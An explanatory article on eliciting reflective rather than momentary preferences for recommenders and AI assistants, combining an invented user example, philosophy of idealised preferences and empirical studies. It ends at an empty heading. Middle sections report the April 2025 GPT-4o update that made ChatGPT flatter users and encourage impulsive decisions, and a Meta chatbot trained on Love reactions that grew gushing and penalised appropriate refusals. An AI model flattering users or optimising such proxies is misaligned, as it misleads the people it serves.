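# Reflective preferences: how to elicit them and whether models can predict them

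## What is the difference between a momentary and a reflective rating?

A *reflective preference* is what a person would favour after considering their goals, the relevant information and the likely consequences. It often differs from what they click on, watch or approve in the moment. This difference matters to builders of recommender systems, the software that picks and orders the items in a feed such as YouTube's home page, and to developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because both rely heavily on quick reactions as evidence of what users want. Reflective preferences can't be observed directly. One proposal is to occasionally ask some people to judge past items carefully, then train a model to predict those judgements for everyone else.

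Dana, an invented user, spends about twenty-five minutes on a video app one evening. The app logs how long she stays on each item and asks her to rate it from 1 to 7 as she leaves it. A week later, the app asks her to rate the items again. Before she does, it shows her a still from each one, reminds her how long she spent on it, and asks what she had wanted from the evening and whether anything has come of the item since.

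| Item | Time watched | Rating at the time | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers quarrelling in car parks, a compilation | 14 min | 6 | 2 |
| Comedy sketch | 5 min | 7 | 6 |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 4 min | 4 | 7 |
| Lecture on pensions, abandoned early | 2 min | 2 | 4 |
| A friend's clip of her new flat | 20 sec | 5 | 5 |

Dana spent the longest on the quarrels and rated them 6 while her pulse was still up. A week later, she can't recall any of them but remembers going to bed late, and she rates them 2. The tap video was dull, but it helped her fix her dripping tap. The sketch does well on every measure, so something fun can also rate well on reflection. Dana spent only twenty seconds on the clip of the flat because that was its full length.

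Five items make ten pairs. Watch time puts four of those pairs in the same order as the later ratings. The quick ratings match on five, the average expected by chance.

These figures are made up and were chosen to disagree. For a real case, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first timeline and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. This shows a gap between what people do and what they say they prefer. But people can state preferences quickly, so the audit doesn't show what they would say after thinking it over.

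### Five terms

Dana's watch time is a *behavioural signal*, anything a system records a person doing, such as clicking, watching, skipping or returning. Her rating at the time is a *momentary rating*, a judgement she gives with little thought during or just after exposure. This rating already differs from her behaviour, since she gave her friend's clip a 5 despite spending almost no time on it.

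Her rating a week later is a *delayed rating* because time has passed. It is also a *reflective rating* because the app took her through a procedure meant to make her consider goals, information and consequences before she answered. People easily confuse the two. If the app had shown her the same seven-point scale on the bus, with no stills and no questions, she would have given a delayed rating with no more thought than the original and a weaker memory of the video. Someone can also reflect on a video five minutes after it ends. Waiting mostly adds information that did not exist earlier, such as whether Dana's tap repair would hold.

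Dana's reflective rating is evidence of her reflective preference, but the two can differ, partly because the rating also depends on how the app asked. She gave the pensions lecture a 4 after seeing only two minutes of it. She may favour such lectures on reflection, or she may like to think of herself as a person who watches them. The question about her goals may also have steered her towards the answer that seemed worthy.

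### The prediction task

Write $x$ for the item, $c$ for the context (who the person is, the hour, what they watched before), $b$ for the behavioural signals, $m$ for the momentary rating and $r$ for the reflective rating. In the first row of Dana's evening, $x$ is the quarrel compilation, $c$ is Dana late in the evening with her viewing history, $b$ is fourteen minutes, $m$ is 6 and $r$ is 2. The task is to find a function $f$ such that

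$$f(x, c, b, m) \approx \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, c, b, m\,].$$

The right-hand side is the expected reflective rating: the average $r$ over all occasions that look the same in item, context, behaviour and momentary rating. For most occasions nobody ever collected $r$. The modeller therefore takes the small sample $S$ of occasions where somebody did, and picks the $f$ that makes the squared errors smallest:

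$$\sum_{i \in S} \big(r_i - f(x_i, c_i, b_i, m_i)\big)^2.$$

With enough data and a flexible enough $f$, the function that minimises this sum approaches the conditional average above. The modeller can then apply this function to the millions of occasions outside $S$.

There is a complication. A recommender has to choose an item before the person has seen it, and at that point neither $b$ nor $m$ exists. What it needs is an estimate from item and context alone, which follows from $f$ by averaging over the reactions the person might have:

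$$g(x, c) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x, c, b, m) \mid x, c\,].$$

A team could use $f$ to fill in the missing reflective ratings for a large log of past viewings, and then train $g$ on the filled-in log. Careful answers from a few thousand people would show how behaviour and quick ratings relate to careful judgement, and the size of the log could make up for the small number of reflective ratings.

The scheme depends on the sample resembling the rest of the users. People who agree to review last week's viewing may well be those who already worry about it, and a model $f$ fitted to their answers estimates what people like them would say. The model also reproduces any flaws in the procedure. If the questions push everyone towards answers that sound worthy, $f$ will predict those answers, and more data of the same kind will not correct the bias.

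The reflective rating $r$ is scarce because giving it takes the user extra time, while behaviour is logged as people use the service. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a review whose contributors include staff of several large platforms, reports that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey responses or paid annotations, and that platforms typically survey a very small fraction of their users. Even quick feedback can be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to an answer by holding a finger on it, and about one message in a thousand received one. A reflective rating takes minutes. If Dana spends two minutes considering each of her five items, the review takes ten minutes, compared with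 twenty-five minutes of viewing, and many people seem unlikely to do that every week.

### What systems optimise now

Most large recommenders work in roughly the same way, on the simplified account that Stray and colleagues give. Moderation removes forbidden items. A fast, crude filter then cuts a pool of up to billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates for this user. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that it does not repeat one topic. The score is typically a weighted sum of predicted responses,

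$$\text{score}(x, c) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{response}_k \mid x, c) + \text{other signals},$$

where the responses are things like sharing, replying or watching to the end, and the other signals include such things as the credibility of the source. Engineers call ranking by predicted reactions "optimising for engagement". X, as Twitter is now called, published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported, and the documentation from X describes the same arrangement: one model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a weighted combination gives the final score.

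If the score gives watch time a large weight, Dana will see more videos of car-park quarrels. The formula doesn't require this weighting, and a platform could add a predicted reflective rating $g(x, c)$ to the sum. Some platforms already include predictions of how users would answer a short satisfaction survey. This is a step in the same direction, though people can answer a short survey without reflecting.

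AI assistants are also trained on people's judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores them on a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some rewards come from models that predict the judgements of paid raters. Han and colleagues contrast these raters, who follow written guidelines, with ordinary users, whose priorities may differ. The contrast is fair, but it mixes up who judges with how carefully they judge. A trained rater may think hard about an answer to someone else's question, while the user who asked it knows what it was for but may tap a heart in half a second.

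The Meta experiment illustrates what the half-second tap rewards. The team trained a model to predict Love reactions and added its score, at different weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the lighter weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the heavier one by 28%. The assistant's tone became noticeably more "bubbly", and helpfulness, as measured by the reward model trained on raters' choices, fell more at the heavier weight. Over-optimised versions began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The predictor also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, since users seldom react to a refusal with Love.

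Han and colleagues acknowledge that the heart is a *proxy*, a measure that is easy to collect in large numbers and stands in for the one that matters. Part of their case for it is that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But Dana would probably come back for more quarrels too. The correlation is between a momentary rating and behaviour, and neither is a considered judgement.

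In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concluded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the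 answer in the moment", but did not describe them.

Other developers have put this aim in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user and says the assistant should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. The most obvious way to measure whether an assistant meets this aim is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) argues for doing this with chatbots that advise shoppers, because customers who rate the conversation immediately are rating their hopes for the purchase, and training on those ratings can reward a chatbot for inflating those hopes.

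### How the proposal developed

Complaints about behavioural data predate chatbots. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) objected that recommender builders habitually ignored what users said whenever it conflicted with what users did. The paper conceded that behavioural data is far more plentiful than explicit ratings, and that an experienced Netflix engineer had judged it better "almost always". But "better" there usually means better at producing clicks and viewing, and the dispute is about whether those are the right goals. The paper also cited a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix gave the example that the company could not tell from its key metric, people watching films, whether a customer got value from the service or was addicted to it.

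Ekstrand and Willemsen's most useful contribution is their analysis of why a user might say one thing and do another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow the behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case following it entrenches the problem. Dana watched two minutes of the pensions lecture and later rated it 4, which fits either explanation, and somebody would have to ask her more to find out which is right. Ekstrand and Willemsen called for recommenders that support people's "better selves" and listed places where users could have a say, from the design of the system to its evaluation. They did not propose training a model on considered judgements.

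In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argued that recommenders should optimise for what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate". This describes an idealised self, and philosophers disagree about how to specify one. Vendrov and Nixon also saw that the obstacle was statistical. Careful human feedback is expensive, so they suggested semi-supervised learning, which combines a few good labels with a lot of unlabelled or poorer data, and active learning, in which the system helps choose which examples people should label. One of their illustrations was a monthly summary of how a user's time was divided between politics, sport, entertainment and education, which the user could then correct towards an ideal split. They called the standard metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about" but did not quantify the correlation,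 and in a note added in 2021 they conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak.

The fullest version so far is a section of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation presents as a rough note and not as a tested system. It imagines a recommender that builds its picture of a user from several sources at once:

- which items the user found worthwhile when rating them a few days later
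- what the user is naturally drawn to
- which items led on to other worthwhile things, and which led to things that felt empty
- when the user would have endorsed doing something else, such as chores or a nap
- occasional longer interviews, to draw out more reflective answers and calibrate the rest

The sources are meant to balance one another, so that the system does not optimize too hard for any one of them. In the symbols above, $b$ is what the user is drawn to, and the interviews come closest to $r$. The ratings from a few days later fall somewhere between $b$ and $r$, because the sketch specifies no procedure for them and delay alone does not make a rating reflective.

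Forethought expects collecting good data to be a serious difficulty. People may not know what they want from what they watch and read, or may misjudge afterwards which items did them good. There may also be a "chicken and egg problem", because a good system needs plenty of data on users' long-term preferences, and users have little reason to supply it until the system is good. Forethought suggests making the reviews less annoying, even fun, and starting with people who want the product enough to put up with clumsy data collection. But these keen volunteers are unlikely to be a representative sample.

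It also suggests that no single user would have to review very much, as long as occasional deep dives tie the predictive model to careful answers. The whole scheme depends on this claim, which Forethought presents only as a possibility. The claim holds if careful judgements can be predicted fairly reliably from what the system can observe. If they depend on things it cannot observe, such as whether Dana's tap still drips, the deep dives will show how large the error is, but a longer log of her viewing will do little to reduce it.

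## Whose judgement is a reflective rating meant to record?

In the prediction task, $r$ is the rating Dana gives after some thought, but this definition leaves open what the thinking is for. Philosophers and economists have described several versions of a person whose judgement might deserve more weight than that person's passing impulses. Anyone who collects reflective ratings relies on at least one of these versions, often without saying which.

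### Four versions of Dana

Suppose the pensions lecture that Dana abandoned after two minutes explains rules that the government has since replaced. She doesn't know this.

The *remembering self* judges an experience by looking back on it. Dana recalls a droning voice and gives the lecture a 2.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people also have desires about their own desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away, and that wish is a *higher-order* desire. Dana wishes that sensible subjects held her attention, so by this standard the lecture gets a 6. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) group higher-order preferences with identities and long-term plans as one layer of a person's preferences. Other layers include immediate wants, practical goals and abstract values, and the layers can conflict at the same moment.

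The *fully informed adviser* is a Dana who knows every relevant fact and considers what the ordinary Dana should want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives Peter Railton's formula that something is good for a person exactly when her fully informed self, considering her situation, would want her to want it. Michael Smith's account of reasons for action also appeals to what people would want if they were fully rational. The adviser knows that the pension rules have changed and gives the lecture a 1.

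In the final case, Dana gets ten quiet minutes to think but no new facts. She works out that she has saved very little, still believes the lecture is accurate, and gives it a 5.

These ratings are invented, but more careful answering would not bring them together, because each is an answer to a different question. Even the two low ratings agree only by accident. The remembering self and the adviser would disagree about the tap video, which was dull to watch but got the tap fixed. The review in Dana's app mixed all four versions. The still prompted her memory, the question about her evening brought in her higher-order desires, the question about what had come of each item added information, and the exercise gave her time. Her actual 4 for the lecture could be a blend of any of these.

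### Why correct a person's wants at all?

People can get what they want and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Cases like these have led many philosophers to say that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were like.

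David Enoch objects that this undermines itself, and Sobel sets out Enoch's argument to answer it. People replace the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, it would always be right, so nobody would have a reason to replace the batteries. Likewise, if Dana's wants determine what is good for her, there is no standard to correct them against. Anyone who does correct them seems to believe in a standard of her good that doesn't depend on what she wants.

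Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour somebody likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between samples, keep their hunger constant and vary the order. These steps help the person learn what each flavour is like, but the person still judges which one they like best, and the tester needs no opinion about which they should prefer. If someone wants something because they have a false picture of it, then in a sense what they want is not that thing.

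This reply justifies telling Dana that the pension rules have changed, or showing her a still from the video so that she rates the right one, but not asking her a question designed to make lectures feel worthier than comedy.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier argued that the fully informed adviser is unworkable. The adviser has to know what each option is like from the inside, and some experiences can only be understood by having them. If she has them one after another, the earlier ones change the later ones. For example, after one first kiss, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. If she instead forgets each experience before the next, each one is fresh, but her verdicts come from different moments and may conflict. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer gwern that reconstructs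 the argument, notes that one rebuttal relies on an unspecified algorithm to weigh those verdicts.

A detective series raises the same problem on a small scale, because Dana can't judge it both as a viewer who knows the ending and as a viewer in suspense.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds two objections, which Norlin (1995) illustrates in a review. First, suppose a blunt person is advised by a version of herself who grasps how much she hurts her friends. That adviser must be able to feel for them, but if the blunt person lacks empathy, she may not care what this more sympathetic version of herself recommends. Second, Rosati doubts that one adviser could compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating either life takes a certain sort of character, and someone who could fully appreciate both might not have enough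 character of her own to prefer one.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts personal ideals among a person's motivations, which gives the adviser something to appeal to. Anton Tupa, whose thesis gwern summarises, thinks a judge could assess a life from facts about it without living it. Norlin says that Rosati raises hard problems without proving the adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information. They do not apply to an account that asks what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing.

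Norlin's narrower account is enough for most ratings of videos. Dana makes a better judgement of the lecture once she knows it is out of date, whether or not anyone could know everything. Rosati's objections matter more over years, when a feed might help turn Dana into a keen reader or someone who loves watching quarrels, and she might endorse her own tastes in either case.

### Is there a settled preference underneath?

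Economists also have a version of the idealised self. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Reconstructing those choices from the flawed ones people actually make is called *preference purification*.

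Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always an underlying preference to reconstruct. They cite an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first wanted $7.12 to sell it. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. In another study, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. That doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

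Even a perfect reasoner's choice may depend on how the options are displayed. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the cake when it is displayed more prominently, just as Joe would.

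Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences. Identifying the agent with slow, deliberate thinking does not help, because slow thinking may have evolved to support quick judgement and may be unable to settle every choice on its own.

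Defenders of purification reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, her own attitudes count against the binge. This is a good answer when a person's attitudes agree, as Dana's do about the quarrels that kept her up late. It doesn't help with the sketch and her friend's clip, because she may have no settled ranking of them. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some cases are easy, such as two energy tariffs for an identical supply, where the cheaper one is better. A video that doesn't contain what its title advertised is probably almost as easy.

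### When asking shapes the answer

Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences when asked for them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also vary with the order of questions and with whether they choose, rate or price the options. On this view, a reflection procedure partly creates the preference it records.

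The statistician Leonard Savage provides an example of careful reflection, which Infante and colleagues discuss. He considered two choices:

- 500,000 dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of 500,000, or a 10% chance of 2.5 million

Savage preferred the certain money in the first choice and the chance of 2.5 million in the second. Write $u$ for the value he places on a prize, in millions of dollars, with $u(0)=0$. Under his own theory of rational choice, the first preference means that

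$$u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(0.5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5).$$

The second preference requires the opposite inequality. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets and noticed that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. Both choices therefore came down to whether he would give up a guaranteed 500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning 2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

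Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think his particular sequence of reflections led to the only correct answer. Another framing might have led him to reverse the first preference instead.

Modellers therefore need to label each rating $r$ with the procedure $q$ that produced it, including the wording, reminders and delay. A model trained on these ratings, $r_q$, predicts ratings given under $q$, and its predictions provide no evidence about the ratings another procedure would have produced.

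Some procedures are still worse than others by almost anyone's standard, such as one that misinforms people. For the acceptable procedures, a designer could borrow a cautious rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose work Infante and colleagues describe. Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices that people made while their attention or judgement was impaired, then rank one option above another only where the remaining choices agree. Dana's app could rank the tap video above the quarrels if every acceptable procedure did so, and leave the sketch and the friend's clip unranked. However, accepting more procedures usually leaves fewer pairs ranked, and someone still has to decide which procedures are acceptable.

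Infante and colleagues suggest describing such work more modestly. An economist modelling unemployment may have to assign one home to a person who has two, without claiming that it is the person's true home. A team could likewise treat $r_q$ as a useful simplification of Dana's mixed attitudes and drop the claim that it reveals what she really wanted.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has mostly avoided these questions. They say the field usually describes recommenders as estimating people's preferences and benefiting them by satisfying those preferences, but has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. In their view, it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research and philosophy have contradicted. They question whether recommenders use genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all.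 Their argument challenges the justification for claiming that recommenders benefit people, but doesn't show that recommendations leave people worse off. It also applies to reflective ratings, because asking people to think longer before answering doesn't explain how choice, preference and welfare are related.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes an explicit criterion for a user's welfare, which is net utility. Using net utility matters for outings because a user who is disappointed by the destination has still had to travel there. When it is doubtful that the user would benefit, the recommender should either make a safer suggestion or abstain and let the user choose unaided. Abstaining also suits cases where the user has no settled preference, but a team would still have to decide whose judgement to use when measuring utility.

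### When the considered answer looks worse

Suppose Dana's colleagues think sketch comedy is for idiots. The sketch made her laugh, took five minutes and didn't keep her from doing anything else. She rated it 7 at the time. A week later, after a question about her goals, she rates it 2 instead of the 6 in the original example, though she has learned nothing new about the sketch.

Sobel's ice-cream argument favours the 7, which is based on what the sketch was like, over the 2, which is based on Dana's picture of herself. A defender of higher-order desires might side with the 2 if Dana sincerely wants to lose her taste for sketches. But she may have absorbed that wish from her colleagues without examining it, and she may also wish she were less of a snob. Sobel notes Smith's argument that theories which base reasons on desires have no grounds for favouring second-order desires over whichever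 desire is stronger.

Slow Boring's *The case against Meta* gives a real example of this guilt in a passage whose writer admits to feeling a bit guilty about indulging in Instagram's entertainment videos. It goes on to argue that if the videos were truly interesting, people would feel satisfied instead. That inference is weak because people can feel guilty about harmless pleasures, and one person's admission doesn't show how often such guilt reflects real harm.

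How much weight a reflective rating deserves therefore depends on what the person took into account while reflecting. Dana lowered her rating of the quarrels from 6 to 2 after considering a late night she had ignored at first, so the 2 deserves more weight. Her 2 for the sketch doesn't, because the only thing she added was her colleagues' disdain.

Asking for reasons would help a designer tell these cases apart, but it would also let the designer reject answers whose reasons they dislike. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is overruling the child's wish, not correcting a mistake. A platform that discards Dana's answer because it considers snobbery silly is doing much the same. It would be more defensible to set the rules in advance and accept any answer based on accurate information, even though some snobbish ratings would be counted.

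### What to decide before collecting data

A designer first has to decide which of a user's selves the rating should represent. An app meant to provide pleasant evenings might reasonably ask Dana to rate the evening as she remembers it, while one meant to help her keep to her plans needs to ask about her higher-order desires. A team that wants both should record them separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between them.

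Choosing the information is difficult because even philosophers who favour idealisation disagree about how much is needed. Sobel reports that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, while David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Shemmer adds that what Dana's informed self could reasonably want for her depends on what it could reliably convey to her. An app that can tell her the pension rules have changed still can't show her what it would be like to retire poor.

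Changing the time horizon can reverse a rating even when the self and the information stay the same. Dana might give the tap video a 4 on the night, a 7 after a week without leaks, and a 1 if the repair fails a year later and floods the kitchen. By then, though, Dana may barely remember the video.

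## How can people be asked to rate items as they would on reflection?

Once a designer knows whose judgement to collect, they have to decide how to word the question, when to ask it, what to show the person first, and whether to query the first answer. Any of these choices can change the rating.

### What to ask

Suppose a week after her evening of videos, Dana answers four questions about each item on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Her answers are again invented.

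| Item | Did you enjoy it? | Was it worth your time? | Would you want more like it? | Would you ideally have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Comedy sketch | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Dripping tap | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Pensions lecture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The enjoyment question asks Dana how watching felt. It leaves out the late night after the quarrels and the tap she fixed.

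Asking Dana whether a video was worth her time makes her consider its downsides and consequences, so her rating of the quarrel videos drops to 2. But the question doesn't specify what to compare the video with. She might compare it with sleep, a better video or doing nothing, and her answer will depend on which one comes to mind.

Asking her whether she wants more like it is a question about the future. She gives the tap video a 1 because her tap no longer drips, so a modeller would be wrong to read that 1 as dislike. "Like it" is also vague, since it could mean more plumbing, more short practical videos or more from the same presenter. A user who knows that her answers affect her feed may also answer tactically, giving a low score to something she liked because she has seen enough of it.

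The last question comes closest to Dana's higher-order desires. It measures her *ideal preference*, which is what she says she would ideally want to choose rather than what she tends to choose. An experiment with 6,488 people has compared recommendations based on these two kinds of preference. This question is probably the most likely to draw answers that merely sound admirable. It also doesn't specify what Dana should imagine knowing, such as whether the pension rules have changed.

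Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, consider what to ask users in a comic dialogue between executives at an imaginary technology company. One executive suggests occasionally asking users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. The phrase about options tells users what to compare their activity with, but a bored bus passenger has so few options that she could give watching a video a 9 without thinking much of it. Another executive suggests showing users a timeline of their past activity and asking them to rate how closely each item matched what their ideal self would do, or how often their ideal self would do it.

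For entertainment, it seems better to ask people how often they would ideally watch something than whether their ideal self would watch it. Dana might ideally watch one compilation of quarrels a week, but if she is asked whether her ideal self would watch it, she has to either approve of the habit or disown it. The executive who prefers the in-the-moment question complains that people don't want to live like saints, but people can at least say so when they are asked how often.

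Averaging such questions into one score would be a mistake. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) paid 145 volunteers to rate 60 films each, once for how far the film was a "want", with short-term value, and once for how far it was a "should", with long-term value. Across the 500 films in the study, the average want and should scores correlated at only −0.22. If they had been opposite ends of a single scale, the correlation would have been close to −1.

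The volunteers also disagreed a lot. When Milkman and colleagues subtracted each want rating from the matching should rating, only about a fifth of the variation in the results came from differences between films. Averaging across the eight or nine people who rated a typical film gave a fairly reliable score. That works for describing films, but not for a question about Dana's evening, which only Dana can answer.

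### Asking later

Waiting lets excitement wear off and consequences appear, but memory also fades, which is one of several sources of error in delayed ratings. The best delay depends on the item. Dana knows by the next morning how much sleep she lost because of the quarrels, but the tap repair takes longer to judge. A single delay for everything is simplest, but it will be too short for some items and too long for others. A team could vary the delay at random for a few hundred users and see whether the ratings level off as the delay grows.

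Ratings made in hindsight also reflect luck, not just how good the choice was. If the repair fails because the new washer was faulty, Dana will probably mark the video down, even though watching it was just as sensible. An ethicist in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues raises another problem with regret. Dana knows how her evening turned out but not how the alternative would have, and she might have regretted the alternative more. If she has no regrets, that may be only because she doesn't know the alternative would have been better.

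### Choosing in advance

People can also choose in advance, before they face a temptation. This captures what they prefer in foresight, as delayed review captures what they prefer in hindsight. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) points out that algorithms instead learn from what people prefer at the moment of decision.

Economists call the extra weight that people give to whatever happens immediately *present bias*. In a simple version, a video gives pleasure $p$ while someone watches it and a benefit $l$ later, and a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 shrinks everything that isn't immediate. The video's value depends on when the person would watch it:

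$$V_{\text{now}} = p + \beta l, \qquad V_{\text{tomorrow}} = \beta(p + l).$$

Suppose a lecture has pleasure $p=1$ and benefit $l=6$, a sketch has $p=5$ and $l=1$, and $\beta=0.5$. For tonight, the sketch scores 5.5 and the lecture 4. For tomorrow, the lecture scores 3.5 and the sketch 3. When the pleasure and the benefit both lie in the future, $\beta$ shrinks them equally and can't affect the order.

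*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) tested this prediction with real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, and between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a prize draw. It compared simultaneous choice, where people pick several items together and will use most of them later, with sequential choice, where people pick items one at a time. According to a retelling in The Washington Times' *Spinach films* (2010), participants picked three films from a list of 24, to watch one straight away, another after two days and the third after four days. Most included *Schindler's List*, but most didn't choose it for the first day.

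As predicted, people picked more "virtues" when choosing simultaneously. They also picked a greater mix, which Read and colleagues had expected for a separate reason. People tend to diversify when they choose several things at once, so someone who fills a week's watch list in one go may add a documentary partly for variety. To isolate the effect of delay, a designer could ask people to choose one item for one future evening.

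Milkman and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. The rentals came from 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered queue of films and could hold three at home for as long as they liked. Whenever they returned one, Quickflix sent the next available film from the queue. Customers were therefore choosing for the future when they added a film to the queue, and for that night when they picked which of the three to watch. To score the whole catalogue, the researchers predicted the volunteers' should-minus-want ratings from the films' genre, age and other features, which explained 44% of the variation in the average ratings.

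Customers held "should" films only slightly longer. They kept a film 2% longer when its score was one standard deviation higher. The estimates imply that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, only a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, though the two films are at opposite extremes of the scores. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had received one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs where the first was more of a "should", and in 11.3% of pairs where it was less of one. Milkman and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived.

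When they analysed customers one by one, 55% held the more "should" films longer, and the rest showed the opposite pattern or none. Morewedge and colleagues cite this study for the claim that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming lowbrow ones. But the customers in the study rented DVDs from a different company, and the differences were too modest to support so sharp a contrast.

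The gap between customers' queues and their evening choices narrowed as they gained experience, which Milkman and colleagues take as a sign that people learn about their present bias and curb it. But a customer could narrow the gap either by watching her documentaries sooner or by changing her queue to include only the documentaries she will watch.

Read and colleagues end by asking whether simultaneous or sequential choice comes closer to what people "really" want. A difference between the two can't answer that question, because choosing in advance removes some relevant information along with the pull of the moment. When Dana chooses on Wednesday morning, she doesn't yet know how tired she will be on Thursday night. Choosing in advance can also take as little thought as tapping a thumbnail, so, like delay, it doesn't make a judgement reflective by itself.

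### What to show first

Replaying the video is the most direct way to remind Dana what she is rating. But the quarrels last fourteen minutes, and watching them again may raise her pulse again, in which case the app collects a second momentary rating instead of a reflective one. A still and a short silent clip would help her recognise the video without provoking the same reaction. They are less fair to the comedy sketch, because its value is in being funny to watch.

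Her usage record can correct her memory. She may wrongly believe that she watched the video of quarrels for five minutes, or that it was the only one of its kind she watched that week. But if the app tells her that this was her ninth compilation since Monday, she may rate the habit instead of the video, so a designer should decide which of them the question is about.

The record also creates a statistical problem, because watch time is one of the model's inputs. If Dana sees "14 minutes" before she answers, the number itself may lower her rating. If it does, watch time will predict her rating partly because the app showed it to her, and the model will seem to predict her preferences better than it does. Hiding the record from a random half of raters would show how much seeing it changes the ratings.

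Telling Dana what else she could have done with the time is riskier, because somebody has to pick the alternative, and that choice can change her rating. Almost any video looks bad compared with reading twenty pages, but most look fine compared with watching another video. It is safer to give her the facts, such as when she started and stopped, and let her say what she would probably have done instead, which for her friend's twenty-second clip is nothing much.

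Sobel's ice-cream argument supports all of this only where it helps Dana see the item accurately. By the same argument, the app should also mention what counts in a video's favour. If it reminds her of lost sleep but never of the joke she repeated to a friend the next day, it can bias her against the video even if everything it tells her is true.

### Challenging the first answer

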